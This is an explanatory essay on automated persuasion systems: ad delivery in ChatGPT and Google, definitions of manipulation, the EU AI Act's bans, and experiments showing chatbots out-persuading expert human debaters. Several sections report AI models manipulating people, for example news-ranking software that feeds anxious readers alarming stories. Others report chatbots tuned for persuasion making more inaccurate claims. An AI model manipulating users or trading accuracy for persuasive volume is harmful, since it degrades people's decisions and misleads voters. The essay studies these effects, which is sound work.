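# Automated persuasion systems: who should control them, and whether human oversight can keep pace

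## Automated influence systems and the people behind them

An automated influence system is software that selects or writes messages for individual people in order to change what they think or do, and uses their responses to improve. Three kinds are in everyday use. Feed rankers, which engineers call recommender systems, order the posts or videos shown to each user of a social network or video service. Ad-delivery systems choose which ads each person sees. Conversational AI, of which OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example, writes replies to what a person types.

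All three run on a repeating cycle. In *The algorithmic persuasion framework in online communication*, Zarouali, Boerman and colleagues (2022) divide it into five parts: data about people, an algorithm that processes the data, a message, how the person processes the message, and the effect. The person's reaction then becomes new data, and the cycle starts again. Zarouali and colleagues see this loop as the main difference between algorithmic persuasion and older forms of persuasion. A billboard, for example, doesn't change in response to how drivers react to it.

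The cycle improves the system's performance on its objective, which is the measured quantity its builders want to increase, such as clicks, viewing time, purchases or changes of attitude. The industry uses "engagement" loosely for activity that a service can log, such as clicks, minutes watched, comments and shares. An objective nearly always stands in for something else the builders want, but the software optimises the measured quantity. For example, a news site maximises reading time to earn revenue, and a fitness app counts completed workouts, presumably to make its users fitter.

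Behavioural targeting uses records of a person's behaviour, or inferences about it, to choose what that person sees. Some of the data are explicit, such as an age or email address that the person knowingly provides. Companies gather other data, such as browsing history, without the person's awareness, and Zarouali and colleagues call these data implicit. The persuading company may collect its own data, use those of a partner such as Google, or buy them from a data broker.

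### A video, an advert and a reply

Suppose someone looking for dinner ideas opens a video app. The app's owner has logs of what this user and everyone else have watched and skipped. The feed ranker selects a shortlist of videos, predicts how likely the user is to tap each one and how long they will watch, and puts the highest scores at the top. A video about a quick curry comes first. The user watches to the end, and the app logs that and uses it in later predictions for this user and people with similar histories. A stranger made the video, and nobody at the company chose to show it. Companies often tune such systems to increase time spent on the service (Burtell and Woodside, 2023, *Artificial Influence*) or conversion rate, the share of people who buy, subscribe or do whatever else the owner wants.

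Neither of those objectives includes changing beliefs. A feed can still shift beliefs as a side effect, and definitions differ on whether that counts as persuasion. Zarouali and colleagues require a deliberate attempt by a persuader. Burtell and Woodside drop that requirement because software can change minds in ways its designers never planned. They cite Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 became convinced that the company's conversational model, LaMDA, was sentient, which Google did not want anyone to believe. The broader definition suits feed rankers better, because an operator who wants more viewing time intends to change behaviour but may also change opinions without planning to.

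Suppose the user now gives up on videos and asks ChatGPT for recipes. In OpenAI's own example, someone researching recipes may see ads for meal kits or grocery delivery. Beforehand, a meal-kit company wrote an ad, described the conversations it wanted the ad to appear beside, and chose an objective. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, lists three objectives, which are views, clicks and conversions. The company also set a maximum bid. For campaigns that pay by the click, the guide recommends starting at $3 to $5.

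When the user asks a question, software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together) and looks for ads close in meaning. A language model then picks candidate ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a second-hand account. Further checks cover relevance, likely engagement, policy rules and the advertiser's remaining budget, and an auction tool determines the winner and the price. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) likewise describes a custom language model that coordinates the sequence.

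OpenAI calls its auction relevance-weighted and second-price. In the textbook version, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's result. If the meal-kit company bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5, it scores 2.0. A supermarket that bids $5 with a relevance of 0.3 scores 1.5 and loses. The meal-kit company then pays $3 for a click, because $3 times 0.5 equals the supermarket's 1.5. A well-matched ad is cheaper to run, which gives advertisers a reason to want better predictions about people.

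The ad is labelled and appears under ChatGPT's answer. The advertiser's dashboard updates view and click figures about every 15 minutes, and advertisers can also set up tracking that records purchases. In describing its early tests, OpenAI said it would use ad performance and feedback to keep improving relevance. If the user has left personalisation on, past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to ads may also affect which ad appears next, according to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*.

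The recipe itself comes from a language model, which produces it word by word from the question, the earlier messages and whatever its training has favoured. Here the cycle runs at two speeds. Over weeks or months, a developer can study logs and ratings and retrain the model. Within a single conversation, each reply depends on what the user has just written, so tone and argument can shift between messages without any change to the model. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the marketing scholar Jake Teeny argues that human persuaders would struggle to adjust that fast. Teeny adds that people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant, which makes chat histories unusually revealing data.

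A chatbot can be optimised for engagement as directly as a feed can. The developers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft first built in Asia, explicitly optimised it for conversation turns per session. Burtell and Woodside cite in-house figures of 23 turns, compared with nine for text conversations between humans, and 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. OpenAI says in its advertising principles that it follows the opposite policy: "We don't optimize for time spent." This is the company's own commitment, and it doesn't rule out optimising for clicks and purchases, which advertisers may select as objectives.

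### Who decides what

Five parties have a hand in what the hungry user sees.

| Party | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Model developer | What data and feedback go into training, and how the model behaves by default |
| Platform | The objective of the ranking, the data it draws on, the auction rules, and which advertisers and topics to allow |
| Advertiser or campaign | The aim, the budget, the bid and the offer; often the audience and the wording |
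| Person influenced | What to disclose, which settings to change, whether to act on the message or leave |
| Regulator | How to apply the law, whom to investigate and what penalty to seek |

One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops the model, runs the platform and operates the auction. Several companies may also share a single role. Since September 2026, selected US advertisers have been able to buy space in ChatGPT through Amazon, but OpenAI still decides which ad runs and when. In *Amazon Owns the Buyer, OpenAI Owns the Moment*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) calls this arrangement an accountability gap. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* describes a similar division in November, in which advertisers set budgets, place bids and upload ads through outside software, while OpenAI's system controls the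 ads on its side.

Only OpenAI can see the whole chain. Advertisers get totals, such as views and clicks, but never the conversations. Users see the ad beside their conversation and can ask why it appeared, but they do not see the ads it was chosen over. They can switch off personalisation, delete their ad data, pay for a plan without ads, or accept fewer free messages in exchange for no ads. With personalisation off, ads still follow the topic of the current chat.

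Regulators approach automated persuasion from outside, mostly through laws that predate it. In 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, examined how existing privacy rules apply to advertising by language models and concluded that the organisations using the models remain responsible.

### Campaigns that software runs, and ads inside the chatbot

The title of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) refers to the third phase in a rough history of online advertising. In the first phase, advertisers dealt directly with publishers. In the second, automated systems traded ad space. The third brings in AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps toward a goal. The ICO found organisations "using or exploring" such tools to set campaign goals, choose and optimise audiences, and coordinate activity across advertising systems. That finding includes organisations that are only exploring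 the tools, and people still control many campaigns.

Advertisers can already leave much of their work to software. Google's AI Max finds searches beyond the keywords an advertiser has picked, writes ad copy from material on the advertiser's website, and can choose which page a click leads to. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, offers businesses ads made from a few written prompts. A month later, MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) described a feature that lets OpenAI modify an advertiser's headlines, resize images, adjust links and translate text. People may then read words that nobody at the advertiser has seen. Writing a different message for each person is a further step, and as of May, Teeny judged AI more useful for targeting ads than for personalising them.

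OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The ads go to adults on the free tier and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI says that they run on systems separate from the chat model and do not influence its answers. It bars political ads and keeps ads away from conversations about health or politics. By 31 August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Most campaigns by then used bidding tied to clicks or to outcomes such as purchases. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, that the ads covered 89 countries, and that more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

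Google is also putting ads in AI answers, starting with search. Its AI Mode, which answers queries in prose, already carried ads in the United States. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in late October Google announced ads for ten more countries, and that it is adding sponsored results to follow-up questions in the US. Google also says that some merchants' special offers will appear within the AI Mode response, whereas OpenAI's cards appear beneath the answer. On 5 December, *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) reported that Google was preparing ads for private conversations with its assistant Gemini, to make up for slowing growth in its advertising business.

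Advertising and conversation are also becoming less distinct. In 2023, Burtell and Woodside imagined a user asking a chatbot companion what to get for dinner and hearing the name of a restaurant that had paid for the mention. OpenAI's September announcement included tests of Sponsored Agents, which let a person who clicks an ad in ChatGPT talk to an agent that a business sponsors. Unlike the imagined user, this person has first clicked on a labelled ad, but the agent can then adjust what it says during the conversation, which a fixed ad can't do.

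Most of the money is still in feeds. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 26 percent from a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) attributes $63.06 billion of it to advertising. At that rate, Meta earns ChatGPT's annualised August figure in about a day and a half.

Spending also doesn't show that the ads work. OpenAI cites an online retailer whose sales were three times its ad spending over 28 days, but this is a single example that OpenAI chose, and some of those customers might have bought anyway. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn, days before the $1 billion announcement, that they saw no results from ChatGPT ads.

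### Authority and feasibility

Two questions about these systems are often confused. The first is who has a legitimate claim to control them, where control means the power to set a system's objective, decide what data it uses, change it or stop it. The second is whether human oversight is feasible when a system changes faster than anyone can read its output. Oversight means the ability of named people to understand what a system is doing, intervene in it and stop it.

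In a hypothetical case, a city health department wants more residents to get a flu vaccine. An elected council has debated the campaign in public, set its objective and kept the right to cancel it. The department buys a system that writes a different message for each of 400,000 residents and revises the messages every hour based on who books an appointment. The council has as good a claim to run this campaign as anyone could have. Yet the three officials in charge cannot know what messages are going out this afternoon, or whether some of them have started to frighten people with falsehoods.

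A property company might secretly pay for four adverts before a local vote on housing. Oversight is easy here, because one employee reads every advert in advance, checks the responses each evening and could withdraw all four within a minute. The company has as much right to campaign as anybody else, but because it hides its name, the voters it wants to sway cannot hold it to account. Hiring a second reviewer would not change that, just as handing the vaccination campaign to a different public body would leave its messages unread.

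## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

If the vaccination system frightened residents with falsehoods, most people would readily call it manipulative. Influence systems can also steer people without false statements, and these cases are harder to classify because philosophers still dispute what counts as manipulation.

Scholars largely agree that rational persuasion is nearly always acceptable and that coercion rarely is. Rational persuasion works through reasons that a person can inspect and reject, while coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is often thought to lie between them, but so does plenty of harmless behaviour. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which is neither an argument nor a threat.

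### Four cases and four definitions

Some invented cases make the disagreement easier to see.

- A shop shows an accurate advert for a $90 weighted blanket to a woman whose late-night scrolling suggests that she is miserable. At lunchtime she would have ignored it.
- A pension company's chatbot answers a customer's doubts about moving his savings with forty accurate facts, in technical language, faster than he can weigh them.
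- A staff canteen's ordering app puts salads at the top of the menu, with a note explaining that it does so because people tend to pick whatever comes first.
- A news app ranks stories to increase reading time. The software learns that anxious readers stay longer after alarming health stories, and gives them more. Nobody at the company wanted this or knows about it.

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Exploiting weakness | Indifference to reasons |
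|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket advert | Yes, if she is unaware of the timing | Yes, if her mood makes the sale | Yes | Yes |
| Pension chatbot | Only if the barrage is a concealed tactic | Yes, if he gives up weighing the facts | Yes, if he cannot follow | Yes, if it picks facts because they sell |
| Canteen app | No | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| News app | No, because nobody intended it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

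The hidden-influence definition comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. On their account, manipulators intentionally and covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how people make them. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Susser and colleagues describe a case much like the blanket advert. Advertising a psychiatrist's contact details on a health website isn't manipulative, but the same advert becomes manipulative, even if every word of it is true, when software shows it to people flagged as possibly depressed at the hours when they feel worst.

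The canteen app's note keeps it from counting as manipulation. Susser and colleagues consider nutrition labels harmless because the labels help people think, but they call putting healthy food at eye level without comment "plausibly manipulative", though perhaps justified. They also argue that a bare warning does not neutralise an influence, because people also need to know who is behind it, how it works and what it is for.

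That is harder when the menu differs from person to person. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser asks what would happen if a cafeteria rearranged its food for everyone who walked in. Websites and apps do this routinely. Susser calls them adaptive choice architectures, where a choice architecture is the way someone's options are arranged and described. For example, when Garmin's fitness app detected that a user had walked less than usual, it displayed a graph of the decline beside "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which was an advert for a $40 sleep programme. Susser adds that people stop noticing tools they use every day. Regular users of the canteen app would presumably stop reading its note, too.

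Klenk objects that some manipulation happens in plain sight. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and buyers warm to the place even though they know why the agent did it. A subscription service makes cancelling so tedious that customers give up, knowing what the company is doing. Susser and colleagues had already answered a version of this objection. They suggest that open temptation and guilt-tripping are usually failed attempts at concealment, and that people can take an influence into account once they know about it. That answer fits the cookies better than the subscription, because customers who recognize the tactic still face the same tedious process. Klenk also worries that if exposure is enough to end manipulation, companies can tell users to be more alert instead of changing their own conduct.

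Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, by which they usually mean conscious deliberation. Disclosure matters less under this definition. The canteen app counts as manipulation whatever its note says, because it still relies on people reaching for the first item without deliberating. But the definition also covers too much ordinary influence. People accept most of what doctors, teachers and friends tell them without deliberating, and they would be worse off if they tried to check it all. Klenk points out that the definition also misses some cases, since peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without bypassing their reason.

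*What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) gives a sufficient condition for manipulation rather than a full definition. The condition is undermining someone's ability to make choices that advance their own goals, for example by preying on emotions, passing whims or mental shortcuts. Casinos keep clocks out of sight, but manipulation doesn't have to be secret, because many human weaknesses affect people's choices just as strongly when they know about them. The blanket advert meets this condition, which also explains why the canteen app seems different. The app helps a diner who wants to eat better with her own goal, although a diner who came for chips has more of a complaint.

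The news app is a problem for any definition of manipulation that requires intention. Susser and colleagues require it, as does the philosopher Robert Noggle, who defines manipulation as an attempt to trick someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Klenk's counterexample is the automated A/B test, in which software shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and adopts the more effective one. A designer who only wants a page that sells can end up with one that manipulates visitors.

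Klenk therefore defines an influence as manipulative if it aims at some effect and its method was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. The aim can be the function of a piece of software, so nobody has to intend anything. The news app is manipulative by this definition because it picks alarming stories to hold attention, whether or not its readers have any reason to be alarmed.

Under this test, the pension chatbot is manipulative if it chooses its facts because they close sales, even if every fact is relevant. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk likewise counts it as manipulation when a politician uses rational arguments only because they win votes and would switch tactics if something else worked better. This result is hard to accept from the customer's side, since a sound argument is equally useful to him whatever the reason for choosing it.

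A larger problem, which Klenk admits, is that generative AI may turn out to be manipulative by definition, in which case the word would no longer separate good uses from bad ones. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily do, so a broad definition may be less of a defect when applied to software than to people. It would still need a workable test. Klenk initially suggests comparing what a system shows with what it would have shown if its purpose had been to reveal reasons. For the news app, somebody would have to build a second ranker with that purpose to make the comparison.

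One could also combine the definitions and treat anything that meets one of them as manipulation. Klenk objects that each criterion adds its own false alarms, and that the remedies differ. A disclaimer may help against hidden influence but does little against pressure. Definitions that depend on somebody's intention also have a practical drawback when the influencer is software, because they exempt a system that learned a trick by itself, even if the trick works on thousands of people.

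### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes outcome harm, which comes from what people end up believing or doing, from process harm, which comes from how the system influenced them. Process harm is damage to people's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking, and it can occur even if they are happy with the result.

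Under their definition, a manipulative output must be likely to shape someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It must do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. It must also be likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Because the definition depends on likely effects, it requires neither a human plan nor proof that the attempt worked.

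Outcome harm and process harm can each occur without the other. An AI system might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might go on to develop an eating disorder. El-Sayed and colleagues would call this outcome harm without process harm. Susser and colleagues describe the reverse, in which a bad habit that someone has fought for years disappears one day because of a well-meaning manipulator. The person would be glad to be rid of the habit but might also be confused and suspicious about why it disappeared.

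The blanket advert does process harm, but its worst outcome is an impulse purchase. The canteen app does little harm of either kind to most people, though a menu that promotes salads could hurt someone recovering from an eating disorder. The news app may do both kinds of harm, and its outcome harm can build up night after night.

The pension chatbot can manipulate a customer even if everything it says is accurate. El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguments in terminology the listener can't understand are manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. If the chatbot gave the same forty facts in plain words over a week, it would do no process harm, and whether the outcome was harmful would depend on the pension. Fitting the facts to the customer's circumstances would not be a problem in itself either. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent process harm in personalisation, such as giving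 someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break. But personalisation also makes manipulation more effective, for instance when a system directs frightening messages at an anxious person.

Company policies on AI mostly target outcomes, such as encouraging self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues want more attention to process, partly because outcomes vary from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They also believe people widely agree that manipulative processes are harmful.

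That agreement may be weaker than they suggest. They concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice, as with a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames clients about their bodies. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any claim of lost autonomy needs empirical evidence. If they are right, critics of a system have to demonstrate this part of the process harm rather than infer it from the definition of manipulation.

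### Benn and Lazar on power and legitimacy

Benn and Lazar think critics of what they call "Automated Influence" focus too much on wrongs to individuals. The term covers roughly what influence systems do, and it includes search engines. They distinguish interactional objections, which concern what one party does to another, from structural objections, which concern how a whole system distributes power, knowledge and resources.

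1. An objection on behalf of individuals has to identify a serious wrong to each of them. The main candidates are invasion of privacy, exploitation and manipulation.
2. Individuals have only a weak claim to sole control of most behavioural data. A viewing log is the joint product of a user and a service, and drawing a justified inference from facts one legitimately knows wrongs nobody.
3. Individual consent cannot justify the system. A model may need data from only a fifth of the population to predict sensitive facts about the rest. Once that many people have agreed, a refusal protects hardly anyone, and giving up the internet is not a reasonable alternative.
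4. One person's data is nearly worthless, so a company that takes it in return for a free service does not clearly exploit that person. The data is precious in bulk, however, and users as a group have let companies control it and the knowledge it yields.
5. Manipulating someone is more serious if it is more likely to succeed and if the resulting choice is much worse. Targeted advertising rarely changes any one person's behaviour, and the stakes are usually low.
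6. Small chances add up across a population, which Benn and Lazar call stochastic manipulation. In a hypothetical electorate of two million, a campaign that changed one vote in 200 would move 10,000 votes, though hardly any voter would have much to complain about.
7. A few people therefore hold great power over whole populations. Because this power grew out of private business, only the consent of those affected could make it legitimate, and their consent is hollow.

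Benn and Lazar call the result a crisis of legitimacy. They do not want governments to take over, since states are already too powerful to be trusted with the same access to people's lives. They also do not think companies can simply fix their feeds by promoting better information, because this would give the same few firms even more control over public debate.

Benn and Lazar's doubts about individual complaints are open to challenge. The evidence that individuals are seldom swayed comes from online advertising in 2021 and earlier. A chatbot can argue back for an hour, so its effects need to be measured separately. By Benn and Lazar's own standard, a higher success rate would strengthen each person's complaint. Averages also hide the people who are hit hardest, such as a reader whom the news app frightens every night. Benn and Lazar's claim is about the typical user, and they accept that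 some people have been seriously manipulated, including those whose view of the world changed because of what feeds and targeted adverts showed them.

Benn and Lazar also argue that manipulators show a person less disrespect when the attempt is unlikely to work. Otherwise, they reason, everyone who was unmoved by a long-shot attempt would have nearly as serious a complaint as someone manipulated by an attempt that was almost certain to work. But suppose a fraudster emails a million people and expects a hundred to pay. Each victim had only a tiny chance of falling for it, but that seems a poor excuse for defrauding them. Benn and Lazar do accept that the damage to a victim's autonomy is the same whatever the odds were.

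The argument about power has its own problems. Benn and Lazar say that the mere belief that others are being manipulated corrodes democracy, because people stop treating their opponents as open to argument. That may be true, but exaggerated warnings about influence systems would do the same damage. Newspaper owners and broadcasters also swayed whole populations long before recommender systems existed. Benn and Lazar's best answer is that only the companies can measure what their systems do. They compare this to a contaminated water supply that only one private company can test, and that company doesn't share the results. This complaint holds even if the effects are small, since nobody outside the companies can confirm that they are.

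It also applies to cases in which no individual has been wronged. The canteen's staff may not object to the salads, but they can still ask who decided what the app should promote and whether they had any say.

### The test in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain AI practices outright. Under Article 5(1)(a), a system is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
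- The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. The ban applies when a system has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. According to the Act's recitals, a company need not intend the harm, and common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law.

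The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which run to well over 100 pages. They are meant to help authorities and companies apply the bans consistently, but they are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), so courts can read the Act differently.

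The blanket advert is almost certainly lawful. Timing it to her mood might count as a manipulative technique, but buying a $90 blanket she doesn't need is not significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) also doesn't list low mood as a vulnerability, although long-term depression might qualify as a disability. The advert could be unlawful if it were for a high-interest loan and the software aimed it at people who cannot pay their rent, because their vulnerability is economic and the debt could ruin them.

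The pension chatbot could break the law without lying. If the company designed the barrage to stop customers from thinking, it is plausibly a purposefully manipulative technique, and losing retirement savings is significant harm. If the new pension is better than the old one, the same barrage is probably legal. The canteen app is the easiest to judge legal, since it explains what it is doing and seriously harms almost no one.

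The news app is the hardest case. Because the Act covers effects as well as objectives, it isn't enough for the company to say it only wanted more reading time. But the word "purposefully" helps the company, at least on a narrow reading, which requires that a person chose the manipulative technique. A broader reading, close to Klenk's, requires only that the technique serve a purpose within the system. The recital about intention doesn't settle which reading is right, because it concerns the intention to cause harm, not the choice of technique. A regulator would also have to show that the app led readers to decisions they would not otherwise have made, and that the resulting anxiety and lost sleep amount to significant harm.

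Article 5 bans manipulation only when, in El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, there is harm in both the process and the outcome, so manipulation that leaves people no worse off stays legal. Benn and Lazar object to a few companies having the power to sway whole populations, however they use it. Most of what troubles them also stays legal, because although Article 5(1)(a) mentions groups of people, a regulator still has to trace significant harm back to distorted decisions.

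## How much these systems change what people think and do

Both Article 5 and Benn and Lazar's doubts about individual complaints depend on how often these systems change what people decide. Since 2021, researchers have tested this in large experiments, mostly on chatbots.

Most of these experiments follow the same plan. People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader for a few minutes, and rate it again. A control group chats about something neutral. The effect is the gap between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in points. A ten-point effect could come from everyone moving from 40 to 50, or from a few people moving a long way while the rest stayed put, so it does not mean that one person in ten switched sides.

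### AI against champion debaters

The toughest comparison with humans comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments, comprising 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. It preregistered all four, filing its plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text with either a person or a leading AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without being told which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

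| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Best of 1,154 entrants over four rounds; top prize £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the topics, about 8 hours of paid research; top prize £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each, £140 an hour; top prize £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

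AI moved people by about 13 points in each comparison. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. An average could mask a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates was higher than AI's. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

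The setting favoured AI in some ways. The humans couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a doctor texting her own patient might do better. These results also don't cover conversations in person or by phone.

### What happened when AI had to slow down

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and could check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. In an analysis that combines both experiments, AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

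The researchers also tested a version of the AI with limits on message length and speed. Debaters had written about 54 words per message in 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The limited version averaged 55 words and 92 seconds, and its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 1.6.

Enforcing the word limit took some care, because the models only loosely followed instructions about length. The researchers therefore reset the target every day with this formula:

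target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already collected. If the goal is 50 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half, the new target is (50 − 30) / 0.5, or 40 words. Turning the finding into a rule for real products would likewise require measuring what a model writes, not just instructing it.

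Hackenburg and colleagues think the lead disappeared because the slower AI could fit in fewer claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was human or AI made no clear difference.

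This is strong evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't show why. The constraint changed speed and length together, so either could account for more of the effect. Each extra claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, whatever is on it, which would resemble the example of the pension chatbot and its forty facts.

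Accuracy seems to matter much less. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

Two large studies appeared on the same day in December 2025. The one in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, compared several ways to make a chatbot more persuasive. It covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

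| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of similar size, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Post-training, the tuning a developer does after a model has learned from its main body of text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. Telling the model to use facts raised it by 27 percent, from 8.3 points to 10.6. Other well-known techniques had smaller effects. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, was less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

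In the third row of the table, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would shift opinion most. With this method, a small open model matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Small open models can often run on a laptop, so rules that bind only the largest developers would leave this kind of persuasion available to almost anyone.

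The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Fact-checking software, which the researchers tested against professional human fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 percent when the model was told to concentrate on facts and 78 percent when it was given other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that 30 percent of the claims would then be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average condition.

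False statements don't appear to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more convincing. David Rand, who worked on both December studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model asked for a huge number of facts will "run out of good ones". A company could therefore increase the number of false statements without ever asking for them, which is a problem for an overseer.

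The other study, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, tested chatbots that argued for election candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the results. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and their support for that candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect was much larger among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. According to Science News, a chatbot arguing for a person's less favoured candidate moved opinion by roughly 10 points in those groups. The effect also reached double digits in a related test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

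Most Americans presumably had firm opinions of Trump and Harris already, which would leave less room for a chatbot to change them. Few participants moved far enough to change how they planned to vote. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice, but the American figure is for warmth towards a candidate, so the two are not directly comparable. Rand drew a looser comparison in Scientific American, saying the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign adverts.

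Across countries and models, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts. Even if a company let both sides use its model on equal terms, voters could still get less accurate information from one side.

### Does personal data help?

Fear of personalised political messages goes back at least to 2016 and Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy notorious for its claims about microtargeting voters. The *Science* study is the largest test of personalisation by chatbots. The researchers gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on nine further details, such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to a baseline effect of 8.5, a gain of about 5 percent. No single method of personalisation added more than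 a point.

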